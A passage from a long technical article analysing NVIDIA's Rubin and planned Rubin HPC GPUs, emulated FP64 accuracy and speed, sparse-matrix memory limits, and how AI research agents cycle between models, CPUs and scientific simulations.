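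Rubin is a poor fit for the integer version. It can do only 250 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, and dividing by 16 leaves less than half its native FP64 speed. It is much faster in FP8, at 17,500 trillion, but that version needs more products. Satoshi Matsuoka directs the RIKEN Center for Computational Science, a Japanese supercomputing center. By the formula that Matsuoka (2026), in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, uses, 12 divisors need 3 × 12 + 1 = 37 products:

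17,500 ÷ 37 = 473 teraflops

NVIDIA's figure of 200 is 42% of this ceiling. Matsuoka suspects that converting the numbers into remainders accounts for much of the difference, and proposes testing a range of matrix sizes to find out.

### Which programs gain

Emulation is most useful for large, dense matrices, because doubling the number of rows and columns multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the work of splitting and reassembling numbers by only four. On a B200, Świrydowicz and colleagues found that the 16-divisor version ran at 0.29 times native speed with 1,024 rows, 2.1 times with 4,096 and 3.65 times with 16,384. On a GB300 system, whose GPU has very little native FP64, an FP8 version ran up to 67 times as fast as the native hardware.

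Materials science stands to gain the most from emulation. CASTEP, one of Vera's weak spots in the Bristol tests, spends most of its time multiplying matrices. NVIDIA reports a 1.5-fold speedup from emulation in Quantum Espresso, a similar program. Solvers that work with large dense matrices can also benefit. Schwarz and colleagues measured speedups of up to 3.7-fold for a standard matrix factorization on the server edition of NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000 GPU.

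The scheme does little for a stencil, which performs only a few operations on each number and has no large matrix to multiply. The same is true of long sums and of sparse matrices, in which most entries are zero.

Świrydowicz and colleagues found a dominant FP64 matrix product in only one of their 11 applications and benchmarks, and estimate that emulation suits less than 10% of HPC. That estimate is weak because their list includes BabelStream, which only measures memory bandwidth, but no quantum-mechanical materials program. The estimate is also based on the number of programs rather than the hours scientists spend running them, so the share could be much larger at a center with many materials scientists.

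### The dispute over accuracy

TechBriefly (2026) reported in January that Dan Ernst of NVIDIA defended emulation by saying "it's still FP64". Nicholas Malaya of AMD, a co-author of the November study, disagrees. In the abstract for his talk *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of FP64 Precision Arithmetic*, he wrote that AMD considers native FP64 necessary "in the near future".

Published tests support part of each position. Świrydowicz and colleagues first multiplied matrices with condition numbers of up to 10¹⁷. The condition number measures how strongly small changes in a matrix can affect a calculation. With enough slices or divisors, the emulated products stayed close to the native ones at every condition number tested.

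In a second test, they scaled the columns of one matrix by random powers of two, from 2⁻ᵐ to 2ᵐ, and divided the matching rows of the other by the same factors. These changes cancel, so the product should stay the same. It did with native FP64, because multiplying by a power of two changes only a number's exponent. The emulated products lost accuracy even at modest values of m and were clearly wrong from about m = 34.

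This happens because all the numbers in a row share one scale. In the two-digit example, a row might contain both 1234 and 0.1234. Two slices cover only the four digits before the decimal point, so the second number becomes zero. Keeping it would take two more slices.

NVIDIA's team had found the same weakness and built a safeguard. Before multiplying, their software examines the exponents and chooses how many slices to use. If it would need too many, or if the input contains infinities or invalid values, it switches to native FP64. Emulation with a fixed number of slices failed a similar test with widely varying numbers, but the version with the safeguard passed. The checks took less than 10% of the running time, and emulation was still up to 2.3 times as fast as native FP64 on NVIDIA's GB200.

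These results are compatible. AMD's engineers tested GEMMul8, a research library from RIKEN, with a fixed number of divisors and no such fallback. Their test is a good reason not to use emulation without a safeguard, but it does not show that NVIDIA's safeguarded version gives wrong answers. However, the safeguard relies on native FP64 hardware, so a difficult matrix would run at up to 33 teraflops on Rubin but only about 1.3 teraflops on a B300.

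In AMD's tests, emulation with Ozaki II gave bit-for-bit identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, while native FP64 results differed slightly. Identical results make it easier to check a program after moving it to a new machine.

Memory use is a bigger drawback. Three 40,960 × 40,960 matrices take about 37.5 GB, but emulation with 16 divisors raised the total to about 120 GB, and the FP8 version needed even more. Lockwood notes in *Ozaki scheme* that many HPC programs are already short of memory.

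Matsuoka makes the most ambitious case for emulation, arguing that software could recast even stencils as FP8 matrix products. His evidence is mainly a performance model rather than measurements of full programs. He concedes that, with current software, sparse matrix products would do better on native hardware, and a three-dimensional Fourier transform on a B300 would take 4.9 to 6.7 times as long as it would if limited only by memory bandwidth.

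His argument is also stronger for the B300 than for Rubin. A stencil with 0.5 operations per byte could run at 4 teraflops with the B300's memory, but native FP64 limits it to 1.3. On Rubin, the same stencil could use 11 teraflops, well within the 33 available. Rubin falls short on programs that do a lot of FP64 arithmetic per byte but can't express it as large matrix products. Laboratories that mainly run such programs have the best reason to consider the MI430X.

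### Supercomputers with Rubin GPUs

On June 22, 2026, at the ISC supercomputing conference in Hamburg, NVIDIA (2026) presented the Vera Rubin platform as a basis for scientific supercomputers. Server makers will build racks with up to 144 Rubin GPUs from NVL4 systems, which each have four Rubin GPUs and two Vera CPUs. NVIDIA gives a rack's speed as 5 petaflops (5,000 teraflops) in native FP64 and more than 7 exaflops (7,000 petaflops) for AI. The FP64 figure is rounded up, since 144 GPUs at 33 teraflops each give 4.75 petaflops. The AI figure matches the GPUs' combined peak speed with 4-bit numbers.

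The announcement named five machines:

| Machine | Location | Builder | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Lion | Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, Germany | HPE | Astrophysics, environmental and life sciences |
| Doudna | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, US | Dell | Fusion, materials, drug discovery and astronomy |
| Mission | Los Alamos National Laboratory, US | HPE | National security |
| Vision | Los Alamos | HPE | Open science |
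| Veritas | Los Alamos | HPE | Research with AI agents |

Veritas, which was new at the conference, will have separate sections for Rubin GPUs and standalone Vera CPUs, so it can also run programs that don't run on GPUs. NVIDIA says Doudna will serve more than 11,000 researchers, and had expected it to launch in 2026.

Blue Lion should start operating in 2027 with about 30 times the computing power of the center's current machine, SuperMUC-NG. NVIDIA's announcement doesn't specify the number format used for that comparison. SuperMUC-NG has a theoretical FP64 peak of about 27 petaflops. Reaching 30 times that would take about 24,500 Rubin GPUs with native FP64, but only about 4,000 with emulated FP64, which applies only to matrix products.

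## Rubin HPC, the GPU planned for 2028

NVIDIA introduced Rubin HPC in a blog post on November 16, the day it announced the 192-CPU rack. The GPU will have more than 50,000 CUDA cores, a record for the company, and a feature NVIDIA calls "sparse data acceleration". It will connect to other GPUs through the seventh generation of NVLink, and NVIDIA expects it to be available in 2028.

Peddie notes that NVIDIA did not disclose the chip's memory, FP64 speed, power draw or price. Memory and FP64 speed matter more for planning a simulation than anything in the announcement, because the two hardware figures in the roofline rule are memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed.

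According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA анонсировала ускоритель Rubin HPC для моделирования и обработки данных* (2026), one server node will combine four Rubin HPC GPUs with two Vera CPUs, giving it more than 200,000 CUDA cores. The current NVL4 systems have the same mix, but with ordinary Rubin GPUs, so a laboratory using them could probably keep its existing division of work between CPUs and GPUs.

The speed of the new seventh-generation NVLink is also unconfirmed. ServerNews cites earlier reports of 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU, which is the speed NVIDIA first announced for the sixth generation. NVIDIA's more recent figure for the sixth generation is 3 terabytes per second, so the seventh might be only 20% faster. Deutscher gives the current speed as 3.6 terabits, but the unit should be terabytes, which are eight times as large.

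### What the core count implies

Rubin HPC will have at least 1.74 times as many CUDA cores as the current Rubin GPU, which has 28,672. In *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'*, Kampman (2026) infers from this that the chip will have four dies, which NVIDIA has not confirmed.

If Rubin HPC uses the same dies as Rubin, it would need four of them to provide "more than 50,000" cores. Each of Rubin's two dies has 14,336 active cores, so three would provide 43,008 and four would provide 57,344. NVIDIA can't simply make the dies bigger, because they are already about as large as chipmaking equipment allows, according to Jon Peddie Research's *rubin makes inference a rack probem*. "More than 50,000" would fit four dies with some cores switched off, which chipmakers usually do so that they can sell dies with small defects.

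Four dies is a reasonable guess, but NVIDIA could also redesign the dies. Tensor Cores make up much of a current GPU, and NVIDIA has written that only certain operations in simulations can use them, and that these often account for a small fraction of the running time. A die with fewer Tensor Cores would have room for more general-purpose cores, and a denser manufacturing process could add still more. TechSpot also thinks several dies are likely, but points out that NVIDIA's picture of the chip doesn't appear to show them.

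The core count is also a poor guide to FP64 speed, because NVIDIA counts CUDA cores by their 32-bit units, and the amount of 64-bit hardware beside them varies widely between GPUs. At Rubin's clock speed of about 2.3 gigahertz, 50,000 cores could do 230 trillion 32-bit operations per second. The table shows what their native FP64 speed would be if Rubin HPC had the same ratio of 64-bit to 32-bit speed as each of three existing GPUs.

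| Ratio taken from | FP64 speed ÷ FP32 speed | Rubin HPC's FP64 speed (teraflops) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1/2 | 115 |
| Rubin | 1/4 | 58 |
| B300 | 1/64 | 4 |

The highest of these is about 30 times the lowest but still well below the 288 teraflops AMD projects for its MI430X.

### Multiplying by a sparse matrix

Sparse data consist mostly of zeros. Deutscher's example is a telescope image in which zeros stand for patches of sky without visible stars. In simulations, sparse data are often a matrix that records which grid points affect one another.

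Suppose an engineer divides a turbine blade into 10 million points, and the forces at each point depend on that point and 26 neighbors. The full matrix would have 10 million rows and 10 million columns. At 8 bytes per entry it would take 800 terabytes, but only 27 entries in each row are nonzero. Programs therefore store just the nonzero values and their positions, which takes about 3.2 gigabytes.

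A small matrix shows how this works:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The program keeps one list of values (5, 2, 3, 4, 1, 6) and another of the columns they came from (1, 4, 2, 3, 1, 4). A third, shorter list marks where each row begins.

To multiply the matrix by the vector (10, 20, 30, 40), the program goes through the lists in order. It reads the value 5 and the column number 1, fetches the first number in the vector, 10, and multiplies. Then it reads the value 2 and the column number 4, fetches the fourth number, 40, multiplies, and adds the two products. The result for the first row is 5 × 10 + 2 × 40 = 130. Engineering programs often solve their equations by repeating such a product hundreds or thousands of times, each time with a better estimate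 in the vector.

Each nonzero entry takes an 8-byte value, a 4-byte column number and a fetch from the vector, and it yields two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Even if the fetches from the vector cost nothing, the current Rubin GPU's memory would set this limit:

22 trillion bytes per second ÷ 12 bytes × 2 operations = 3.7 trillion operations per second

That limit is 11% of Rubin's native FP64 speed. NVIDIA has since listed a lower bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second, which would reduce the limit to 3.2 trillion operations per second.

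Fetching entries from the vector also uses memory bandwidth, though, because the entries can be anywhere in memory. NVIDIA's GPUs read at least 32 bytes at a time, four times the size of one entry. The next table shows how the limit changes at 22 terabytes per second.

| Where the vector entries come from | Bytes moved per nonzero | Limit (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip cache | 12 | 3.7 |
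| Memory, 8 bytes at a time | 20 | 2.2 |
| Memory, 32 bytes at a time | 44 | 1.0 |

Real programs fall between the first row and the last. The vector for the turbine blade takes up 80 megabytes and might fit in a large GPU's cache, but with 500 million points it would take up 4 gigabytes and would not fit. Programmers can reduce the problem by renumbering the points so that neighbors have nearby numbers, which makes a 32-byte piece more likely to contain several useful values.

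### What hardware for scattered access could do

NVIDIA has not explained how sparse data acceleration works. It does not appear to be the "sparse" feature of NVIDIA's existing Tensor Cores, which requires at least two zeros in every group of four numbers. AI developers can train or trim a neural network to fit that pattern, but the shape of the blade determines where the nonzero entries are in the turbine matrix. Each row of that matrix has 27 nonzero entries among 10 million.

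One thing new hardware could reduce is waiting. According to TechSpot, NVIDIA says that GPU cores often sit idle in this kind of work because their data haven't arrived. The number of fetches a GPU must have in progress to keep its memory busy is:

fetches in progress = bandwidth × time per fetch ÷ bytes per fetch

If a fetch takes 700 nanoseconds and brings in 32 bytes, sustaining 22 terabytes per second requires about 480,000 fetches in progress at once, or 2,150 for each of Rubin's 224 SMs. The SMs in NVIDIA's recent data-center GPUs hold at most 2,048 threads each, so one fetch per thread is not enough, and a thread waiting for a column number can't yet request the vector entry. Hardware like Vera's graph prefetcher, which requests such entries ahead of the program, could make the additional requests.

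Hardware could also reduce wasted traffic. It might fetch 8 bytes instead of 32, combine requests for neighboring addresses, or keep more of the vector on the chip. In the worst case above, keeping the entire vector on the chip would make the program 3.7 times as fast. A program whose vector already fits in the cache would gain nothing from this change.

With all of these methods, each nonzero entry still takes up 12 bytes. Shrinking the column numbers from 4 bytes to 2, for example by storing the distance from the previous entry, would raise the limit from 3.7 to 4.4 trillion operations per second. Beyond that, only more bandwidth or shorter numbers would raise the limit, so adding cores would not help.

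NVIDIA describes Rubin HPC as a "balanced design", in which data movement grows along with computing power, but this can't be assessed without a figure for memory bandwidth. If bandwidth grew by the same factor as the core count, it would reach about 38 terabytes per second, and the limit for the sparse product would rise to 6.4 trillion operations per second. If bandwidth stayed at Rubin's 22 terabytes per second, Rubin HPC's 50,000 cores would have the same limit as Rubin's 28,672.

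### Stencils, sorting and reductions

NVIDIA says Rubin HPC should speed up sparse matrix operations, stencils, sorting and reductions. It connects them to climate modeling, engineering, genomics and financial risk, where programs repeatedly pick a few scattered values out of a huge dataset and calculate with them. That description fits some of the four operations much better than others.

A stencil on a regular grid needs almost no scattered access. In the temperature update, the neighboring cells are at fixed distances in memory, so the GPU can read them in long runs, and bandwidth limits the speed. Climate models on irregular grids, such as ICON, are closer to the sparse product, but how much scattered access slows them depends on how the program arranges its data. A model with 90 layers of air can use one list of neighbors for all of them, and if it stores each column of air together,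 the GPU can read a long run of useful numbers after each lookup.

Sorting matters in genomics. Sequencing machines read DNA as short fragments, often about 600 million for one human genome. Software finds where each fragment belongs in a reference genome and sorts the fragments by position. A common method, radix sort, puts the records into 256 piles according to 8 bits of the position, then repeats this for the next 8 bits. Four rounds are enough because 32 bits can number every position in the genome. If each record takes 8 bytes, each round reads 4.8 gigabytes and writes the same amount, so all four move about 38 gigabytes. At 22 terabytes per second, moving that data takes 1.7 milliseconds.

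In practice the sort takes longer, partly because consecutive records go to different piles and the GPU has to write to many places at once. Hardware that collected the records for each pile and wrote them together would help. FP64 speed would make no difference, since sorting involves no floating-point arithmetic. Loading the fragments from storage would take far longer than sorting them, so a faster sort might barely shorten the whole analysis.

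A reduction combines many numbers into one, such as a total or a maximum. A bank might estimate its risk by recalculating the value of each of its holdings in 100,000 market scenarios and adding up the values in each scenario. If the numbers are side by side in memory, the GPU performs one addition for every 8 bytes it reads, so reading 22 terabytes per second limits it to 2.75 trillion additions per second. Scattered-access hardware can't raise that limit, but it could help if the bank also wanted a separate total for each of a million customers. The GPU would then have to add each holding to its customer's total, which could be anywhere in memory, and cores updating the same total at the same time would have to take turns.

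### The claim of three times Blackwell's performance

NVIDIA wrote in a social media post that the chip delivers "3x the performance of NVIDIA Blackwell", as quoted in Lilly's *NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7* (2026). NVIDIA did not specify in the post which Blackwell chip or program the comparison is based on. AiSeek's *NVIDIA Announces Rubin HPC, a GPU with More Than 50,000 CUDA Cores* (2026) reports that the longer announcement has no performance figure. NVIDIA did not explain how it arrived at the number, which is almost certainly a projection because the chip is two years from sale.

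Blackwell includes the B200 and the B300, which have the same memory bandwidth but very different FP64 speeds. The table shows what "three times" would mean for several measures, with the current Rubin GPU for comparison.

| Measure | Blackwell | Three times Blackwell | Current Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 8 | 24 | 22 |
| 32-bit arithmetic (teraflops) | 80 | 240 | 130 |
| Native FP64, B200 (teraflops) | 40 | 120 | 33 |
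| Native FP64, B300 (teraflops) | 1.3 | 3.9 | 33 |

The 32-bit figure is close to the 230 teraflops that 50,000 cores would reach at Rubin's clock speed, so the claim may describe peak 32-bit arithmetic. If it describes memory-bound programs, Rubin HPC would run them only 9% faster than the current Rubin GPU, which already has 2.75 times Blackwell's bandwidth. If it refers to the B200's native FP64 speed, Rubin HPC would be 3.6 times as fast as Rubin in programs dominated by native FP64 arithmetic.

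It's also unclear how much power Rubin HPC would need for the extra speed. NVIDIA's June projections assumed 1,800 watts for each Rubin GPU. If Rubin HPC had twice as many dies as Rubin and used twice as much power, it would draw 3,600 watts, three times the 1,200-watt limit of the B200 in NVIDIA's GB200 systems. At that power, tripling the B200's performance would not improve performance per watt.

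### A separate chip, and the wait for it

A separate scientific GPU makes good technical sense. AI companies buy most of NVIDIA's large GPUs and have little use for FP64 units, while many simulations have little use for Tensor Cores. A chip for both groups therefore includes circuits that each group doesn't use. AMD has already split its range this way. ServerNews describes Rubin HPC as formally a return to traditional HPC for NVIDIA.

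The commercial case is less certain, because designing a large chip is expensive and supercomputing centers are a small market. This is probably why NVIDIA emphasizes sorting, finance and genomics as well as physics. NVIDIA also expects AI agents to start many more simulations than people do now. A chip for all these customers might have less FP64 hardware than physicists would like, since sorting needs none and much data analysis needs little.

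Laboratories also have other choices before 2028, including AMD's MI430X, which is due in 2027 (Guyot, 2026, *Avec Rubin HPC, NVIDIA dévoile un monstre*). AMD promoted its native FP64 at SC26 (Kampman, 2026, *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC*). The MI430X should also have 23.3 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, close to the 24 that Rubin HPC would have at three times Blackwell's bandwidth. CUDA programs have to be adapted for AMD's GPUs, but many large scientific codes already have an AMD version because the American supercomputers Frontier and El Capitan use AMD chips.

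The current Rubin GPU is the easier choice for a laboratory that already uses CUDA, and NVIDIA says its native FP64 suits simulations that need the highest accuracy. Suppose a center could start using a Rubin machine at the beginning of 2027 or a Rubin HPC machine of the same price at the beginning of 2029. By the end of 2032, the first would have run for six years and the second for four, so the second would have to be 1.5 times as fast to have done the same amount of work, though it would also have more years of use left.

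With a 9% gain in memory-bound programs, the center would lose a lot by waiting. If bandwidth increased 1.74 times, as the core count does, waiting would be worthwhile. A center whose programs are mostly dense FP64 arithmetic can't make the estimate until NVIDIA publishes the GPU's dense FP64 speed.

Software can also speed up scientific work in the meantime. The Event Horizon Telescope is a network of observatories that studies black holes. NVIDIA says that cuPhoton.xBeam, a new CUDA-X library for the telescope's data, cuts a month of processing to eight minutes, a speedup of about 5,400 times. Speedups that large usually come from new algorithms or a move from CPUs to GPUs, so this one can't be used to predict how much other programs would gain. But a group with old code may gain more by rewriting it than by waiting for a new chip.

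NVIDIA's plans may also change before 2028. ServerNews cites the precedent of Rubin CPX, a specialized Rubin chip announced for AI models that process very long inputs. Huang said it introduced "a new category of processors", according to ITPro's *Nvidia hails ‘another leap in the frontier of AI computing’*, but NVIDIA later changed its plans for the chip. NVIDIA has also reportedly scaled back Rubin Ultra, once planned as a four-die GPU, which is another reason for caution about a four-die Rubin HPC. A center that installs its machine in stages could buy current GPUs first and decide about Rubin HPC once NVIDIA has published the chip's bandwidth and FP64 speed.

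## How AI agents use the processors and simulations

A research agent works in a cycle. An AI model running on GPUs proposes something to try, CPUs run the code that sets up the test, a simulation performs the test, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes what to try next.

NVIDIA illustrates this cycle with a small program that prints "Hello, world!". The model generates a command to compile and run the program. A CPU executes the command, and the output becomes part of the model's input for the next step. Research agents do the same with much larger programs.

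### One research cycle

Suppose an agent is looking for a drug molecule that binds tightly to a certain protein. The model proposes a change to a known molecule and writes the new version as a SMILES string, a line of text that describes its atoms and bonds. Ethanol, for example, is `CCO`, two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom, with the hydrogen left out. The model also writes a script that turns the string into a three-dimensional structure, places it next to the protein and surrounds both with water.

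A CPU runs the script in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps faulty code from damaging anything outside it. If the script fails, the error message goes back to the model, which writes a corrected version. This can happen several times before the simulation starts.

A molecular dynamics program then runs the simulation, and another program uses the atoms' motion to estimate how strongly the molecule binds. If a new group of atoms is too big for the protein's pocket, the estimated binding is weaker, and the model might try a smaller group next.

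The table shows which NVIDIA product is meant for each step.

| Step | NVIDIA product |
|---|---|
| Propose a candidate | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, running on Rubin GPUs |
| Run the model's code and prepare data | Vera CPUs, for example in the 256-chip rack for agents |
| Simulate, if the program runs on GPUs | Rubin GPUs with CUDA-X libraries, and Rubin HPC from 2028 |
| Simulate, if the program runs only on CPUs | The rack of 192 Vera CPUs |
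| Interpret the result and propose again | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL |

A laboratory doesn't have to buy all of these from NVIDIA. The steps exchange only text and files, so a model from another company could start a simulation on AMD hardware.

Some laboratories are already building such agents. NVIDIA describes two from Los Alamos, one for fusion research and one for cancer treatment. The fusion agent generates hypotheses about inertial confinement, in which lasers or other drivers compress a small fuel pellet. NVIDIA calls the participation of human experts "essential" in this kind of work.

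### The model in Nemotron for Science

Nemotron 3.5 Super VL is an open model, so researchers can download it, retrain it and run it on their own machines. It accepts images, such as charts, as well as text ("VL" stands for vision-language). NVIDIA (2026) introduced it on October 15 for agents that do office work and presented it as a model for science a month later.

According to Deutscher, the model has 124 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and uses about a tenth of them at a time. The model's name on NVIDIA's download page includes "120B-A12B", which means roughly 120 billion parameters with 12 billion active.

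Using only a tenth of the parameters makes the model much faster. A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read the active parameters from memory. At 2 bytes each, 12 billion parameters take up 24 gigabytes, so the current Rubin GPU's memory sets this limit for a single conversation:

22,000 gigabytes per second ÷ 24 gigabytes per token = about 920 tokens per second

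If all 124 billion parameters were active, the limit would be about 90. Generating text for one user is therefore memory-bound, like a stencil. Servers produce more text per memory read by generating it for many users at once.

NVIDIA says the model can run on anything from a supercomputer to the DGX Spark, its desktop computer for AI. The full model takes up 248 gigabytes, which fits in one Rubin GPU but not in the DGX Spark's 128 gigabytes of memory. Storing the model with 4-bit numbers would shrink it to about 62 gigabytes, so it would fit in the DGX Spark but run far more slowly than on a Rubin GPU. A laboratory with confidential data might accept the slower speed to keep the data in the building.

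The design also draws on Mamba-2, an alternative to the Transformer, the standard architecture for language models. A Transformer stores information about every earlier token and goes back over it for each new one, so long sessions take more memory and computation. Mamba-2 instead keeps a fixed-size summary, which suits agents because program output can make their sessions long.

On November 16, NVIDIA (2026) published a chart comparing Nemotron with three other models on 11 scientific benchmarks, and Nemotron led on seven. It scored 75.9 on ChemBench, a broad test of chemistry knowledge, but only 39 on ether0, where many of the answers are molecules the model must construct. Constructing molecules is closer than answering knowledge questions to what an agent does when it proposes a candidate.

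One outside test of a smaller model in the same family was less favorable. K-Dense's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning as a Science Agent* compared the 30-billion-parameter Lightning model with Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, on 15 research tasks. Gemma had the higher overall score on 13 of them. K-Dense ran each task only once per model, and the result may not apply to the larger Super VL. Still, the result is a good reason for a laboratory to try several open models on its own tasks before choosing one.

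### The dataset and the training recipe

The chemistry dataset, LitmusBench v0.2, has nearly 50,000 questions. They draw on molecular properties and experimental data from drug discovery, such as how well a molecule dissolves and how the body processes it. Researchers can use the questions to train a model or to test it, but they need to test it on questions it hasn't trained on, since it may have memorized the answers to the others.

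NVIDIA's training recipe uses drug metabolism as its example. The model receives a molecule and the enzyme that acts on it, and must predict what the molecule turns into. For instance, the enzyme alcohol dehydrogenase turns ethanol, `CCO`, into acetaldehyde, `CC=O`. The examples come from MetxBioDB, a database of experimentally confirmed reactions.

A laboratory converts each record in a spreadsheet of its own experiments into a question and an answer. NeMo Gym, an NVIDIA software package, presents the questions to an AI model and scores its attempts. A second package, NeMo RL, adjusts the model so that attempts with high scores become more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning, requires a way to score the final answer but no examples of good reasoning.

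The recipe scores answers by how similar they are to the correct molecule. A common way to do this is to list small structural features, such as a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen atom, and calculate:

similarity = features in both molecules ÷ features in either molecule

If two molecules share 30 features and another 10 occur in only one of them, the similarity is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Partial credit helps at the start of training, when few answers are exactly right. But it also lets the average score rise while the number of exactly correct answers stays the same, so a laboratory should track both.

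In an optional step before reinforcement learning, a stronger model, such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, writes worked solutions for Nemotron to imitate. According to an AI-generated summary at the top of NVIDIA's post, training on examples improved accuracy by 12% and reinforcement learning added a further 17%. If both gains are relative, the total is about 31% (1.12 × 1.17 ≈ 1.31), which would take a model from 40 correct answers out of 100 to about 52.

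The life sciences companies Lila Sciences, Terray Therapeutics and Therna are using or customizing the model for work such as extracting chemical knowledge, planning experiments and designing drugs. Argonne National Laboratory in the US and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany are building it into their research agents. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science* (2026) lists RIKEN as doing the same.

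### Lila's quantum-dot result

According to 24/7 Wall St., Lila trained a version of Nemotron that designed recipes for quantum dots with 61% accuracy, beating OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a much lower cost per answer. Quantum dots are crystals a few nanometers across that emit light whose color depends on their size. A recipe specifies the ingredients, their amounts, the temperature and the reaction time.

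The lower cost is easy to believe, because Nemotron uses so few parameters at a time. The accuracy is harder to interpret, because 24/7 Wall St. does not report how many recipes the test included, how Lila scored them, or what GPT-6 Astra achieved. Chance alone could move a score of 61% by about 10 percentage points in either direction if the test had 100 recipes, or about 3 points if it had 1,000.

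How a recipe is scored matters even more. It might count as correct because it matches a published one, or because a laboratory followed it and got dots of the right color. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026), a study of methods for making solid materials, explains that a model may have seen the published recipe in its training data, so a test based on matching may mostly measure whether the model can rediscover known routes. Such a test would also count a new recipe as wrong even if it works.

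High scores can mislead in other ways. The study cites a model that was 98.6% accurate at telling which materials chemists can make. But the model's examples of materials they can't make were 80,000 structures that researchers had selected by computer, not materials that chemists had tried and failed to make.

The study's own test uses 240 real syntheses. A language model compares two recipes for the same material and picks the one it expects to work better. It sees each pair twice, in both orders, because models sometimes favor whichever option comes first. The researchers then turn these choices into a score for each recipe using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches:

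chance that A beats B = score of A ÷ (score of A + score of B)

A recipe with a score of 3 should beat one with a score of 1 three times out of four. The researchers can then check the model's ranking against the laboratory results. A similar check on Lila's recipes would be much more informative than the 61% figure.

Lila Sciences' *Building the agent-driven era of science with NVIDIA BioNeMo agent toolkit* describes agents that search the literature, run simulations and use models trained on data from the company's automated laboratories. The company says these agents "can now run every step of the scientific method".

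### Libraries that an agent can call

An agent doesn't need to write a simulation from scratch. It can write a short program that calls a library, which is a collection of ready-made functions. NVIDIA released several new CUDA-X libraries for its GPUs at SC26. Deutscher describes four tools:

| Tool | Use |
|---|---|
| cuPhoton.xBeam | Analyzing data from the Event Horizon Telescope |
| cuPhoton.xLens | Simulating the plasma in fusion reactors |
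| cuSpa | Calculating the outlines of cells, to study their structure and how they interact |
| rapids-singlecell | Analyzing data on individual cells |

NVIDIA is making cuSpa open source. The existing tool rapids-singlecell now comes in a container, a package that includes all the other software the tool needs. Containers are useful for agents because installing scientific software often fails, and after each failure the agent has to read the error messages and make corrections.

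NVIDIA also offers BioNeMo, a collection of biology tools that agents can call. They include programs for predicting a protein's structure and for docking, which estimates how a molecule fits against a protein. NVIDIA says more than 50 companies use the tools. In the drug example, an agent could use docking to reject poor candidates in seconds and run the long simulation only on the best ones.

The ring that the Event Horizon Telescope observed around the black hole M87* is 42 microarcseconds wide (NVIDIA, 2026), about the size of an orange on the Moon seen from Earth. Astronomers have to combine recordings from telescopes on several continents to see it. NVIDIA says cuPhoton.xBeam cuts the time for an analysis from a month to eight minutes, which means an agent could try 180 variations a day instead of 12 a year.

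Deutscher says only that the tasks "historically took a month", without naming the hardware or the older program. Even moving from a single Vera core, which can draw 80 gigabytes per second, to an entire Rubin GPU would raise memory bandwidth only 275 times. The remaining factor of about 20 in the claimed speedup would have to come from better algorithms, more GPUs or removing manual work.

NVIDIA gave a clearer baseline for cuPlasma, a fusion library it introduced on December 1. In a simulation with more than 2.2 billion cells, 60 Rubin GPUs took just over four days, while 60 CPU-based systems took four months, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia introduces fusion simulation software in US energy work*. That is nearly 30 times faster. One Rubin GPU has about 18 times the memory bandwidth of a server with two AMD chips and ordinary DDR5, so hardware could account for much of the gain.

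### What limits the cycle

"For agents tackling science and engineering, faster simulation means faster discovery," Buck said at SC26. How much faster depends on the rest of the cycle. In an invented example, each cycle takes 2 minutes of model time, 3 minutes of CPU work and 25 minutes of simulation, or 30 minutes in total. If the simulation runs three times as fast, the factor NVIDIA claims for Rubin HPC over Blackwell, the cycle takes:

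2 + 3 + 25 ÷ 3 = 13.3 minutes

The agent then works 2.25 times as fast, not three times. The next table shows the effect of other changes, including a CPU that does its part 1.8 times as fast.

| Change | Minutes per cycle | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 1 |
| CPU work 1.8 times as fast | 28.7 | 1.05 |
| Simulation 3 times as fast | 13.3 | 2.25 |
| Both | 12 | 2.5 |
| Simulation takes no time | 5 | 6 |

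A faster CPU makes little difference before the simulation is sped up. Afterward, the same CPU improvement shortens the cycle by 10%, because CPU work takes up more than a fifth of the cycle instead of a tenth. Faster simulation hardware alone could make this agent at most six times as fast.

Faster simulation also increases the demand for other hardware. In the original cycle, an agent uses the model for 2 minutes out of 30, so 15 agents could take turns on the same GPUs. With the faster simulation, only six or seven could. If each simulation takes four days, as in the fusion example, the speeds of the model and the CPU work hardly matter.

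An agent can also save time by proposing better candidates. An agent that needs 45 attempts at 13.3 minutes each takes 10 hours to find a good candidate, the same as one that needs 20 attempts at 30 minutes each. A model that proposes better candidates could therefore save as much time as a threefold faster simulation.

Current language models have a lot of room to improve as chemistry agents. *Crucible* (2026) tested several, including models from DeepSeek and Qwen. They did best at carrying out experiments. Their weakest areas were planning how to make a molecule and, for most models, closed-loop optimization, in which an agent uses each result to choose the next experiment. The best model at predicting reaction yields only matched a program that gives the same answer for every reaction.

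The study also found that chemical knowledge can hurt an agent's results. In one set of tasks, agents looked for good conditions for the Suzuki–Miyaura reaction, which joins two carbon-based molecules using a palladium catalyst. The three models with the highest overall scores started with XPhos or SPhos, two popular additives for the catalyst, and rarely tried triphenylphosphine, a simpler one. These three models, and a fourth that did the same, scored lower on average on these tasks than the rest. Faster hardware would let such an agent run more experiments, but the agent might still not try the right additive.

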